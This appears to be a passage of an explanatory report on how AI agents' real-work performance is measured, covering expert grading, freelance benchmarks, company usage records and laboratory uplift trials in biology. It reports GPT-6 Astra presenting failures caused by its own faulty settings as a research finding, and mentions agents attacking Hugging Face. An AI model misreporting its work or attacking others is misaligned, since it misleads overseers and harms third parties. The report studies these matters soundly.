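Graders also disagree. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* cites a finding by SemiAnalysis, a research firm, that GDPval's experts agreed with each other only 71% of the time on a sample of the tasks. To see what this does to a score, suppose that there are only two verdicts, that one of them is right, and that each expert independently reaches it with probability *q*. Two experts agree if both are right or both are wrong:

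*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71

This gives a *q* of about 0.82. If a model's work is truly better in 20% of comparisons, a single grader would prefer it in about 31% (0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.18). If it is truly better in 80%, the grader would prefer it in about 69%. This disagreement therefore pulls scores towards 50% and makes good and bad models look more alike. A majority vote of three experts would be right about 92% of the time but would cost three times as much. The calculation does not hold if the experts differ in taste, because then there is no right verdict.

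OpenAI also built an automatic grader for GDPval, which agreed with the experts about 66% of the time, five points less than they agreed with one another. For any one comparison, it is almost as good as a second expert, but it is riskier to use for ranking models. If a grader is biased towards long, neatly formatted answers, averaging over more tasks won't remove the bias, because it affects every task in the same way.

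The latest GDPval figures are harder to interpret. In November 2026 OpenAI reported results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra while writing 22% fewer tokens. Without the underlying scores, readers can't tell how often either model matches a professional, and outsiders can't rerun the test because it is internal.

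SemiAnalysis also objects that GDPval puts everything the model needs into the prompt, even though finding the relevant material is a large part of most jobs. Its own test, GDPx, published in November, covers eleven fields. One finance task requires the agent to work through about 2,000 files on the purchase of a snack company. The best model completed 12% of the work overall, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, Under30CEO reports. GDPx tasks are harder than GDPval's in several ways, so the low scores don't show how much of the difficulty comes from searching.

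### Freelance jobs and the client's standard

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on jobs that somebody has already paid for. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that warns about risks from AI, and the data company Scale AI collected 240 projects from 358 freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The projects took a person 29 hours on average. An agent gets the client's brief and files, up to 24 hours and a fixed budget. Professionals then judge whether its product is as good as the freelancer's.

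When the index was launched in October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of jobs. Welingelichte Kringen's *AI maakt nu 41 procent van echte freelanceklussen af* (2026), an article on a Dutch news site, gives the leaderboard of 10 November 2026:

| Model | Jobs done as well as the freelancer |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
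| Gemini 4 Argon | 17.1% |

The Center for AI Safety says the score doubles every three months. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% is about four doublings in a little over a year, so the claim fits the end points. But it depends heavily on one model, Fable 5.2. Without that model, the record would be 21.3%, and the score would have doubled every four months. Neither pace can continue for long, since two more doublings from 41.3% would exceed 100%.

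The share of paid work that agents complete may differ from the 41.3% of jobs they complete, because the projects vary widely in price. Together they were worth more than $140,000, an average of over $580, but half of them cost $200 or less, so a few large projects evidently account for much of the money. Agents do best at making sound effects, logos, advertisements and reports, and at finding and sorting data. They have most trouble when many files must fit together, as in a construction drawing or a 3D model of a house that has to be right from every side. If the jobs they complete are mostly the small ones, their share of the paid work is well below 41.3%.

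Programming jobs also often fail, according to Welingelichte Kringen, even though agents do well on automatic programming tests. The maintainers' rejections may partly explain this, since a freelance client judges more than whether the program runs.

The index leaves out conversations with clients, projects that last for months and anything done by hand. No one in this test can ask what the client meant, which is an advantage some freelancers have.

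### Meeting most of the requirements

A rubric breaks a piece of work into separate requirements, so a grader can mark each one and show where the work fell short. Google DeepMind and Artificial Analysis used rubrics in their Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) test. Experts from 83 occupations helped prepare its 200 tasks, each of which would take an experienced professional three to eight hours. In one task, the agent receives the plans, sections (cut-through views) and elevations (exterior views) of a five-storey building. It has to check that the doors and windows match across all the drawings, then make a presentation of the errors with excerpts from the drawings as evidence.

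Claude Fable 5.2 led with 56.6%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 54.3% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 53%. Spider's Web's *Piszą wiersze, a nie radzą sobie z planem budynku* (2026) explains that these are weighted averages of the harder requirements each model met, not shares of projects finished without error. The researchers did not consider these differences statistically conclusive.

On the Remote Labor Index, by contrast, Fable 5.2 completed nearly twice as many jobs as Opus 5.5. The jobs differ, so Fable 5.2 may be better at the kind of work that freelancers do. A small lead on a rubric can also become a large lead in accepted work. If a job has ten requirements and the client insists on all of them, an agent that meets each one independently 90% of the time satisfies the client on 35% of jobs. An agent that meets each one 95% of the time satisfies the client on 60%.

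Some designers deal with this by failing any submission that contains certain mistakes. On Harvey LAB-AA, a set of legal assignments, a submission has to meet every requirement, and one with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2. On Agents' Last Exam, which tests professional work and gives partial credit, OpenAI put Astra only 5.5 points ahead. That second comparison is uneven because, according to IBTimes UK, Astra's score covers all 122 tasks and Fable's covers 113.

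### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI tested models on work its staff do regularly and judged the results as it would judge an employee's. The idea began when Anson Ho, one of its researchers, tried to automate his own job. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, Ho argued that AI safety researchers already rely on subjective ratings when testing models for dangerous behaviour, and that more fields should do the same with everyday tasks because conventional benchmarks keep having the same problems. The agents of the time failed every task he gave them, but he predicted that this would change by the end of the decade.

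Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch AI extended the trial in October 2026 to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could hand the task over to a model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, still count this as failure, because every output would have been rejected or sent back for revision if a person had submitted it.

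One of GPT-6 Astra's errors shows how a mostly competent piece of work can be worthless. The model had to run a pilot experiment on other AI models, and it set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs never produced an answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Someone reading only the write-up might have believed this, and a grader with a rubric could still have awarded points for the working code, the completed runs and the clear report.

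Fable 5.1's worst failure was less serious. It had many examples of Epoch AI's graphics to learn from but made a chart too crowded to understand, while a designer given the same task made a clean, simple one. Both cases fit a broader pattern that Hong and colleagues found, in which models did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than at work that requires judgement or picking up a pattern from examples. Models could suggest promising research directions, for instance, but struggled to turn them into experiments someone could run.

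In November, Epoch AI repeated the exercise with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models met the employee standard, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. So the index can show which models are strongest, but not whether the strongest is good enough for a particular employer.

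The result is striking next to the Remote Labor Index, where the move from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 more than doubled the share of jobs done as well as a freelancer. A small sample could explain an apparent conflict between the two tests in October. GPT-6 Astra completed 20.8% of the freelance jobs. If it had the same chance of satisfying Epoch AI on each task, it would fail all 11 about 8% of the time. A model that fails all 11 tasks could plausibly have a true success rate as high as 24%.

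Chance is a weaker explanation for Fable 5.2. At a 41.3% success rate, 11 straight failures would happen about three times in a thousand, so rejection of all 11 tasks would point to a real difference in the work or the standard. One plausible difference is that a freelance job comes with a brief and the files it needs, while Epoch AI's tasks require the model to gather context itself. Another is that an employee's work has to fit what colleagues did before it.

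Epoch AI's choice of tasks makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. It dropped one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the organisation now partly automates that step. If all tasks count equally, restoring it with full marks would raise a 65% average over 11 tasks to only about 68%. But it would also raise the number of tasks ready for automation from none to one, which is more useful to know when planning next year's staffing. Terminal-Bench removes saturated tasks for the same reason, to keep distinguishing between models, but a measure of how much of a job AI can do needs to include them.

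Outputs that fail can still save time, but someone has to find and fix the mistakes, and the pilot experiment shows that the worst ones may be hard to see. Hong and colleagues suggest that this may be why AI's economic impact has grown more slowly than its benchmark scores.

### Judgement in research

METR's November 2026 update, by Kinniment and colleagues, included tasks that depend on judgement alongside the longer tasks used for new time horizons. In one of the judgement tasks, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This task suits human graders because a bad evaluation can look sound. For example, the airline tasks in τ-bench looked sound until an audit found that an agent could pass many of them by doing nothing.

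The published accounts of this task are hard to reconcile. Newsroom America, summarising *MIT Technology Review*, reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both could be true if the bar marks a design worth discussing and "useful" means one that METR would run. But that is a guess, and "borderline above the bar" shouldn't be read as "borderline useful". Together, the two statements support the more modest conclusion that the designs improved considerably in a year but METR's staff still found none of them useful.

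In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. No experiment can establish how good a philosophical argument is, so a score can be checked only against the scores of people whose judgement the evaluator trusts. A model that disagrees with them may have poor judgement or may have noticed something they missed, and the evaluator can't tell which from the grade. By contrast, when the task is to design an evaluation, METR could in principle run the design to see whether it gave informative results, though that would take much longer than reading it.

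METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. A time horizon is estimated from hundreds of tasks and thousands of runs, while the change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" is a step on a scale with no units. That change can't be converted into a doubling time or used to predict how long the next step will take.

### Whose standard, and at what cost

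Some expert verdicts would be the same anywhere. Any competent researcher would reject a supposed discovery that came from faulty experimental settings. But the crowded chart failed because Epoch AI prefers simple graphics, and a magazine with a busier style might have run it after small changes. When a rubric mixes errors with matters of taste, the score partly measures how well the model imitates one organisation. That is what the organisation needs to know, but the score may not apply as well to other employers.

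The organisation that sets the standard often has an interest in the result. OpenAI sells the models that it grades on GDPval v2, and the Center for AI Safety exists partly to draw attention to rapid progress. Epoch AI's staff were judging whether software could do their own jobs. These interests could bias grading in different directions. They don't show that anyone graded unfairly, but they are a reason to prefer blind grading and to include some human work, so that readers can see how often the same judges reject that too.

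The choice of tasks also affects the scores. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* describes how professionals wrote the tasks for APEX-Agents, which covers the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The designers then used language models to help make the tasks harder, and it is unclear how far this moved the tasks away from the professionals' normal work. A low score on tasks chosen to be difficult is weak evidence of how a model would perform on ordinary office work.

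Graders' time is the main reason these studies stay small. Six models on 11 tasks produce 66 outputs. If an expert took an hour over each, one round of grading would take more than a week and a half of full-time work, and having three experts grade everything would take about five weeks in total. The 240 jobs of the Remote Labor Index produce 1,200 outputs for the five models in the table alone. If experts find their rubric was badly worded, they have to read everything again, whereas a program can regrade stored work with almost no extra effort.

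## Records of agents doing real work

Expert grading is expensive partly because someone has to write or buy every task. A company whose staff use agents all day already has records of many real tasks and what the agent did on each. In 2026, OpenAI and Google began publishing success rates from such records. The rates were much lower than many people had expected from the growth in time horizons.

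### How OpenAI scores its researchers' requests

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, draws on requests that members of the company's research organisation gave to coding agents for their work. OpenAI uses "researcher" broadly, to include people who build infrastructure or manage projects. The records cover most of the organisation's use of agents.

OpenAI groups these requests by an estimate of how long a person would have taken; nobody timed a person doing them. It uses another AI agent to judge which requests succeeded and leaves out sessions whose outcome was uncertain. Its chart of success over time also omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

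Leaving out the uncertain sessions could change the success rate a great deal. Suppose researchers start 100 sessions, 50 have a clear outcome, and 23 of those succeed. The published rate would be 46%, but the rate for all 100 could be from 23% to 73%. Work with a clear outcome is also the kind that test suites cover best, so even these records may miss some of the messiest requests.

In November, OpenAI published a second report, the *Research acceleration* update, under the same main title. Between March and October, agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents therefore did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on the shorter ones in March.

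The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. OpenAI's report gives rates for monitoring and launching training runs and for writing inference code, which runs a finished model for its users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, adds two more:

| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
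| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Success rates vary similarly across broader categories. From August to October, agents succeeded on 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of research infrastructure tasks, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. A single time horizon for "AI research" would average over tasks that agents usually complete and tasks they usually fail.

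The two reports may also count success differently. In September, OpenAI said that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention. In November, it described agents as completing tasks "on their own". OpenAI changed its method between the two reports, so their figures can't be combined into one trend.

Interventions also explain how OpenAI could announce in September that it had built an "automated research intern" when agents were still failing most four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent could meet that definition, which sets no minimum success rate, with a lot of help.

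### Better agents or different requests

Researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and their choices may change as agents improve. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that this could explain part of the rise.

The rates in the table suggest how large the effect could be. If half of an agent's requests are for monitoring and half for inference code, its average success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to three quarters of the requests, the average rises to 65.5%, even though the agent is no better at either. A change in requests alone could double the average from 25% to 50% only if researchers moved nearly half of them from the hardest kind of work in the table to the easiest. That seems a lot for seven months, so the agents very probably did improve,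 but by an uncertain amount.

OpenAI has evidence of changes in the mix of tasks that would push the average success rate in both directions. Between January and August, agents spent notably more tokens on monitoring runs and giving technical help, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates. Researchers also began to hand over longer and higher-level tasks, which would lower the average. Grouping tasks by length removes only part of this second effect, because two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty.

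Some of the changes were unrelated to the agents' ability. After agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI restricted its training environments and moved more people into safety work. The documented time staff spent on safety and alignment was 77% higher in September than in January.

The number of new posts in an internal support channel where OpenAI's researchers ask about technical problems fell during 2026. Attendance also dropped at several teams' office hours for people with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. There might be other reasons for these declines, but OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. This evidence doesn't depend on a classifier, and it fits well with the 72% success rate on technical questions.

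### Nine minutes and sixteen minutes

Google included a chart like OpenAI's in its October 2026 release of Gemini 4 Argon, but for only one period. In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used both companies' data to estimate that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes long at OpenAI.

Naam raised the OpenAI figure above what the company's own data would give, to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. The 80% horizons extrapolated from Epoch AI's Capabilities Index are roughly six hours for Google, 41 times his figure, and nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. By his count, the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated real task lengths by a factor of more than 100.

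Part of this gap comes from the extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon that METR had measured was about four hours, for Claude Mythos Preview, which is 15 times Naam's figure for OpenAI rather than 33 times. The comparison is imperfect because Mythos Preview is an older model from another company, but it requires no assumption about how the index relates to task length.

A larger part may come from whose hours are counted. METR times people who are new to a project, and in its small comparison they took five to 18 times as long as the project's maintainers. Naam acknowledges that the gap between a generally skilled programmer and an expert in the particular field could be as much as tenfold. If OpenAI's and Google's estimates are for people who know the code, a tenfold correction would reduce the gaps from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times, or from about five doublings to about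 two.

It is hard to tell whether the correction applies, because OpenAI's September description refers only to the time "a human" would take, which could mean a team member or a competent outsider. Even if it does apply, Naam's figures are more useful to a research manager, whose staff already know the code.

Ambiguous requests affect the 80% horizon particularly strongly. If more than one request in five can't be completed as written, no agent can reach 80% success on tasks of any length, and the horizon is zero. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. But researchers make such requests in real work, and an agent might be able to complete some of them by asking a good question, so it isn't obvious that an evaluator should correct for all of them.

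The choice of 80% also affects Naam's claim that real work is falling further behind the benchmark trend. A rough calculation shows why. It treats the two groups of tasks as if they had typical lengths of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, then draws a curve of METR's form through the two success rates for each month:

| Month | Success at 2–4 hours | Success at 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
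|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October 2026 | 46% | 35% | 2 hours 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, not much slower than METR's four months. The 80% horizon grows by less than a third in seven months, consistent with Naam's observation that it rose slowly between June and October. Progress in the same records can therefore look rapid or nearly stagnant, depending on the success rate used to define the horizon.

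These horizons are all imprecise. The table's data start at two hours, and both 80% values are far below that, so they depend on the assumed curve. The October 80% value matches Naam's 16 minutes only by coincidence, because it leaves out his upward adjustment. If 10% of the October requests were impossible, excluding them would raise the 80% horizon from 16 to 26 minutes and the 50% horizon from about 2.2 to 3 hours.

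Slow growth at 80% could still be real. Agents may be getting much better at long tasks while still failing a persistent share of short ones, perhaps because the short tasks they fail need information that nobody wrote down. For a researcher who wants to hand over work without checking it, those failures matter more than an occasional success on an eight-hour task.

Researchers chose which tasks to give agents, and this strengthens Naam's case in one respect. People seldom delegate work that they expect an agent to do badly, so agents would probably succeed less often across everything researchers do than they do on delegated tasks. In OpenAI's September data, high-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text that agents wrote.

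Naam's figures are good evidence that a company can't expect an AI agent to succeed at several hours of the company's own work just because the agent has a benchmark horizon of several hours. He acknowledges that METR and *AI 2027* expected some gap between benchmark results and real work. His figures are weaker evidence that the gap will persist, because they cover only a few months.

### METR's trial with software developers

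A company can't work out how much time an agent saves from its success rate alone. Suppose a task takes a developer three hours, and an agent succeeds 46% of the time. If the developer spends 20 minutes instructing the agent and checking its work, and does the task by hand whenever the agent fails, the average time falls to just under two hours. If instructing and checking take an hour and a half, the average is a little over three hours, which is longer than doing the task without the agent.

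In 2025, METR ran a randomised controlled trial to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced open-source developers. The trial randomly varied whether they could use AI models from early 2025, and they worked more slowly when they could.

That result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes data released in February 2026 suggesting that newer models speed developers up materially. But METR also concluded that its method had become unreliable because the developers' habits had changed along with the tools.

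Some developers declined to take part, or withheld certain tasks, because they expected AI to speed up the work and didn't want to risk having to do it without AI. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the rest, saving 25% of the total time. If the developer withholds four of the tasks that AI would speed up, the measured saving on the remaining six is only 8%. METR therefore thinks the true speedup was probably larger than it appears in the raw data.

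Many developers had also begun to run several agents at once. Three tasks that each take 90 minutes by hand would take a developer four and a half hours. With three agents running in parallel, the developer might finish all three in two hours, less than half the time. A trial that records time per task would still show a slowdown, because each task took longer than 90 minutes.

iXBT reports that by mid-October, more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once at peak times, and over 10% were running at least 16. A repeat of METR's trial could measure a whole week's output instead of the time each task takes, but it would have to compare weeks of different work, and developers would have to work without agents for much longer.

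METR has been looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of coding agents' transcripts, which would be close to OpenAI's method. Such analysis covers far more work than a trial, but it has no comparison group, so someone has to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI.

### What happens around the task

Most test suites use tasks that are well defined and self-contained. Lee points out that a task at work is often connected to other tasks and other people, that its goal may change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Field records include some of these complications without anyone having to design them. They also show what people do with an agent's work and which jobs they keep for themselves.

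At OpenAI, people still supply nearly all the main ideas. According to Infobae's account of the November report, researchers credited people with every idea they named as central to GPT-6 Astra, while models helped to carry them out. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers in pre-training, the first and largest stage of a model's training, described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring still named only ideas that came from people. A test of isolated tasks would not capture a contribution like Codex's suggestion, because nobody had set it as a task.

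Records can also show how much people use agents. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agent usage a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, up from about $1,500 in September. In an internal poll reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the company's latest internal model to a 2024 model plus help from a mid-career engineer. These figures suggest that researchers find agents valuable, but the researchers don't pay for the usage themselves, and heavy use doesn't necessarily make research faster.

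Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety and security report, draws that distinction. Some components of AI research are becoming automated, with people still involved, but Google found no significant acceleration of the whole process. Both findings can be true because people still have to do the work that agents don't. If agents did half of a project's work instantly, the project would still take half as long as before. OpenAI also expects such bottlenecks and says its overall progress probably won't keep pace with its measures of agent use.

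Anthropic reports the share of its AI research and development work that Claude "led", meaning that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. In August 2026 that share was 26%, and none of the measured tasks ran entirely without people. The figure can't be ranked against OpenAI's 46%, which is a success rate.

### Why outsiders can't check the records

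Readers have to trust OpenAI's estimates of task length and its classifier's success labels, because the requests in its records contain its code, unreleased models and research plans. The company says it balances transparency against the need to protect security and proprietary information. With SWE-bench, by contrast, anyone can download the problems and look for faulty tests. OpenAI describes its measurements as preliminary and says such measures are complex to develop and validate.

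The classifier's errors could also change over time. According to TechRadar's summary of the November report, work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct. If newer agents make mistakes that are harder to notice, the classifier might count more bad work as successful, and the measured success rate would rise faster than the real one.

The companies also have an interest in the results, though this doesn't show that any figure is wrong. OpenAI sells agents, and it had publicly set a target of September 2026 for its research intern before announcing it. A company that has promised stricter safeguards once AI speeds up its research may instead have a reason to find little acceleration.

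Naam praises OpenAI for setting a standard of openness and says that Google appears to be following. But in *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's 217-page report, Zvi complains that he often had no way to tell what the report's scores meant. Naam criticises Anthropic for releasing less detailed data and for making METR redact the most compelling evidence from its report on the company.

An outside auditor could check a lot without publishing any secrets. Two engineers who knew the code could relabel 200 randomly chosen sessions to estimate the success rate to within about seven percentage points and see how often the classifier was wrong. They could also estimate how long each task would take a team member and a newcomer, which would settle much of the dispute over Naam's comparison.

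## Laboratory trials: can novices do more with an AI's help?

METR's trial with software developers measured how AI affects skilled people. In biology, safety researchers have worried more about unskilled people. A lack of skill, rather than knowledge, often stops an untrained person from making something dangerous in a laboratory, and that skill usually takes years of practice. If a chatbot could replace some of that practice, it would help students and honest researchers, but governments would also have to worry about many more people being able to make something dangerous.

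Written tests suggested that AI might help novices do more in the laboratory. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) found that OpenAI's o3 scored twice as well as expert virologists on hard virology questions. But such questions can't show whether a beginner could keep cells alive with o3's help.

### How an uplift trial works

To test whether AI helps novices do more in a laboratory, researchers recruit people with little laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same laboratory, tasks and internet access, but only one may use AI models. Random assignment should make large groups similar in talent, patience and prior knowledge, so a clear difference in results probably comes from the AI.

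The comparison group has internet access because a determined beginner can already find textbooks, videos and forums online. A chatbot that only repeated Wikipedia would produce little or no uplift.

Participants hand in what they made, such as a tube of cells or a DNA sample, and scientists measure it against a standard set in advance. A participant's own belief that the work succeeded doesn't count. The scientists don't know which group a sample came from, so their expectations about AI can't affect the result. Participants do know whether they have an AI, which could affect how hard they try.

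### Eight weeks at the bench

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial of this kind. Active Site, a non-profit that tests AI in biology, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. The 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions.

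Everyone first took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. The researchers blocked all known AI tools on the internet group's laptops, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants could read online forums but not post questions.

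Participants had five tasks. Three "core" tasks (growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus) together represented the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The other two were measuring small volumes of liquid, as a warm-up, and measuring RNA. Participants got a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked.

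| Task | Success with AI and internet | Success with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Before the trial, the researchers chose completing all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four people with AI and five without it completed all three, so AI gave no measurable advantage.

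The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, though chance could explain any one of these differences. The best evidence of a benefit comes from the cell-growing task, which the AI group completed about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% succeeded with AI and 63% without, a statistically significant difference. But Hong and colleagues compared the groups on several tasks without adjusting for the number of comparisons, which makes it more likely that at least one difference would look significant by chance.

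They also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent evidence, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. A few extra people who get started can raise the count at every later step. A statistical model that used only the furthest step each person reached still put the probability that AI helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

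The one exception among the 22 steps was the last step of assembling DNA. Models often recommended the wrong DNA sequences and materials for this task. The AI group first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but didn't get the list right any sooner. The AI group seems to have lost its advantage at this point. Fourteen people in the AI group produced enough virus, compared with nine in the internet group, but only four of the 14 completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the nine. Participants had to succeed at growing cells before they could try to produce a virus, so assembling DNA was the only core task the other ten people in the AI group hadn't completed.

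### What nine successes can show

In Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, the AI group's success rate on the core tasks was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters or more than doubling it. The paper acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the result. If two more people in the AI group had completed the core tasks, that group would have had the higher success rate.

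The researchers had planned for many more successes. They expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At those rates, 75 people per group would have given the trial a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 250 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%.

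To get more out of the data, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model that allowed for differences in difficulty and in people's ability. They estimated that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. This analysis wasn't part of the original plan, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison would have had with more successes. (The upper limit of 2.62 is the same in both analyses, but they estimate different things.)

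The trial rules out the effect its designers expected if that effect is stated in percentage points, but not if it is stated as a ratio. They expected AI to make success 2.1 times as likely, which is inside the interval for the main comparison. They also expected a gain of 21.6 percentage points, but the upper end of the interval is 6.9 points. Four of the 77 novices with AI succeeded, so the true success rate for similar novices using these models is probably below 13%, far short of the roughly 40% that the designers' expectations imply.

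The absolute success rate matters most for predicting whether a particular beginner with a chatbot will succeed, and in mid-2025 success was unlikely. If thousands of people might try, the ratio of success rates with and without AI matters more, because an AI that doubles a small success rate also doubles the number of people who succeed. The trial does not rule out an effect of that size.

### What forecasters expected

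*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports predictions that 77 people made before the results were in: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks.

Superforecasters came closest, with median forecasts of 8% without AI and 16% with it. Virologists, who knew the work best, overestimated beginners the most, with medians of 30% and 40%. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would multiply the success rate by about 1.33, close to the model's estimate of 1.32 for the core tasks, whereas the superforecasters' medians imply a doubling. The virologists may have misjudged how hard the work is for beginners more than they misjudged the effect of AI,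 although 17 people are too few to conclude much.

The results changed forecasters' risk estimates only slightly. In a follow-up survey, the median probability of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028, defined as one causing at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage, fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would complete the core tasks if the trial were repeated with 2026 models, and 11% if it were repeated in 2030.

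If those forecasts are right, researchers would learn little about gradual progress from repeating the trial at the same size, because distinguishing a true success rate of 7% from one of 5% takes about 1,700 people per group. A trial with 75 per group would still easily detect a large jump, such as 25% succeeding with AI and 5% without. The forecasters said they would put the risk of a major outbreak at 0.7% if that happened.

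### The red button

A much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, looked more closely at how beginners and chatbots work together. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues gave ten employees with no laboratory experience about three days to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. Five could use the internet and OpenAI's o1 model, and the other five could use only the internet.

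On the first attempt, three people finished with AI and one without. After a second attempt, the totals were four with AI and three without, and a chemical test found the protein in samples from three of the four and two of the three. If the AI made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least this large in its favour would still occur by chance about one time in four. An expert also briefly guided anyone who got stuck, so the results don't show what participants could have done without expert help.

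While designing the study, the researchers tried a version of ChatGPT that could see and talk, expecting beginners to prefer it to text. It confidently told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. An experienced technician would ignore this, but a beginner can't easily tell whether the button is missing or just hard to find. The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 in a mode that researches a question at length, but participants then complained that they lost time reading the long answers.

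Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should focus on describing how AI helps or misleads people instead of testing for statistical significance, because people and laboratories vary too much. Observation is the only way to discover something like the red-button problem. But it can't show how many of the people who succeeded with AI would have succeeded without it, which a government would want to know when deciding whether a model needs stricter safeguards.

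Their advice on choosing a task has a similar weakness. They recommend one that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that there is room for uplift to show. Active Site's core sequence met this condition, but almost nobody completed it with AI either. They also suggest dividing the work into stages and letting everyone attempt each stage, even after failing the previous one. This could help, because in Active Site's trial, someone who never managed to grow cells never got to try producing a virus.

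### Unpublished studies in Britain

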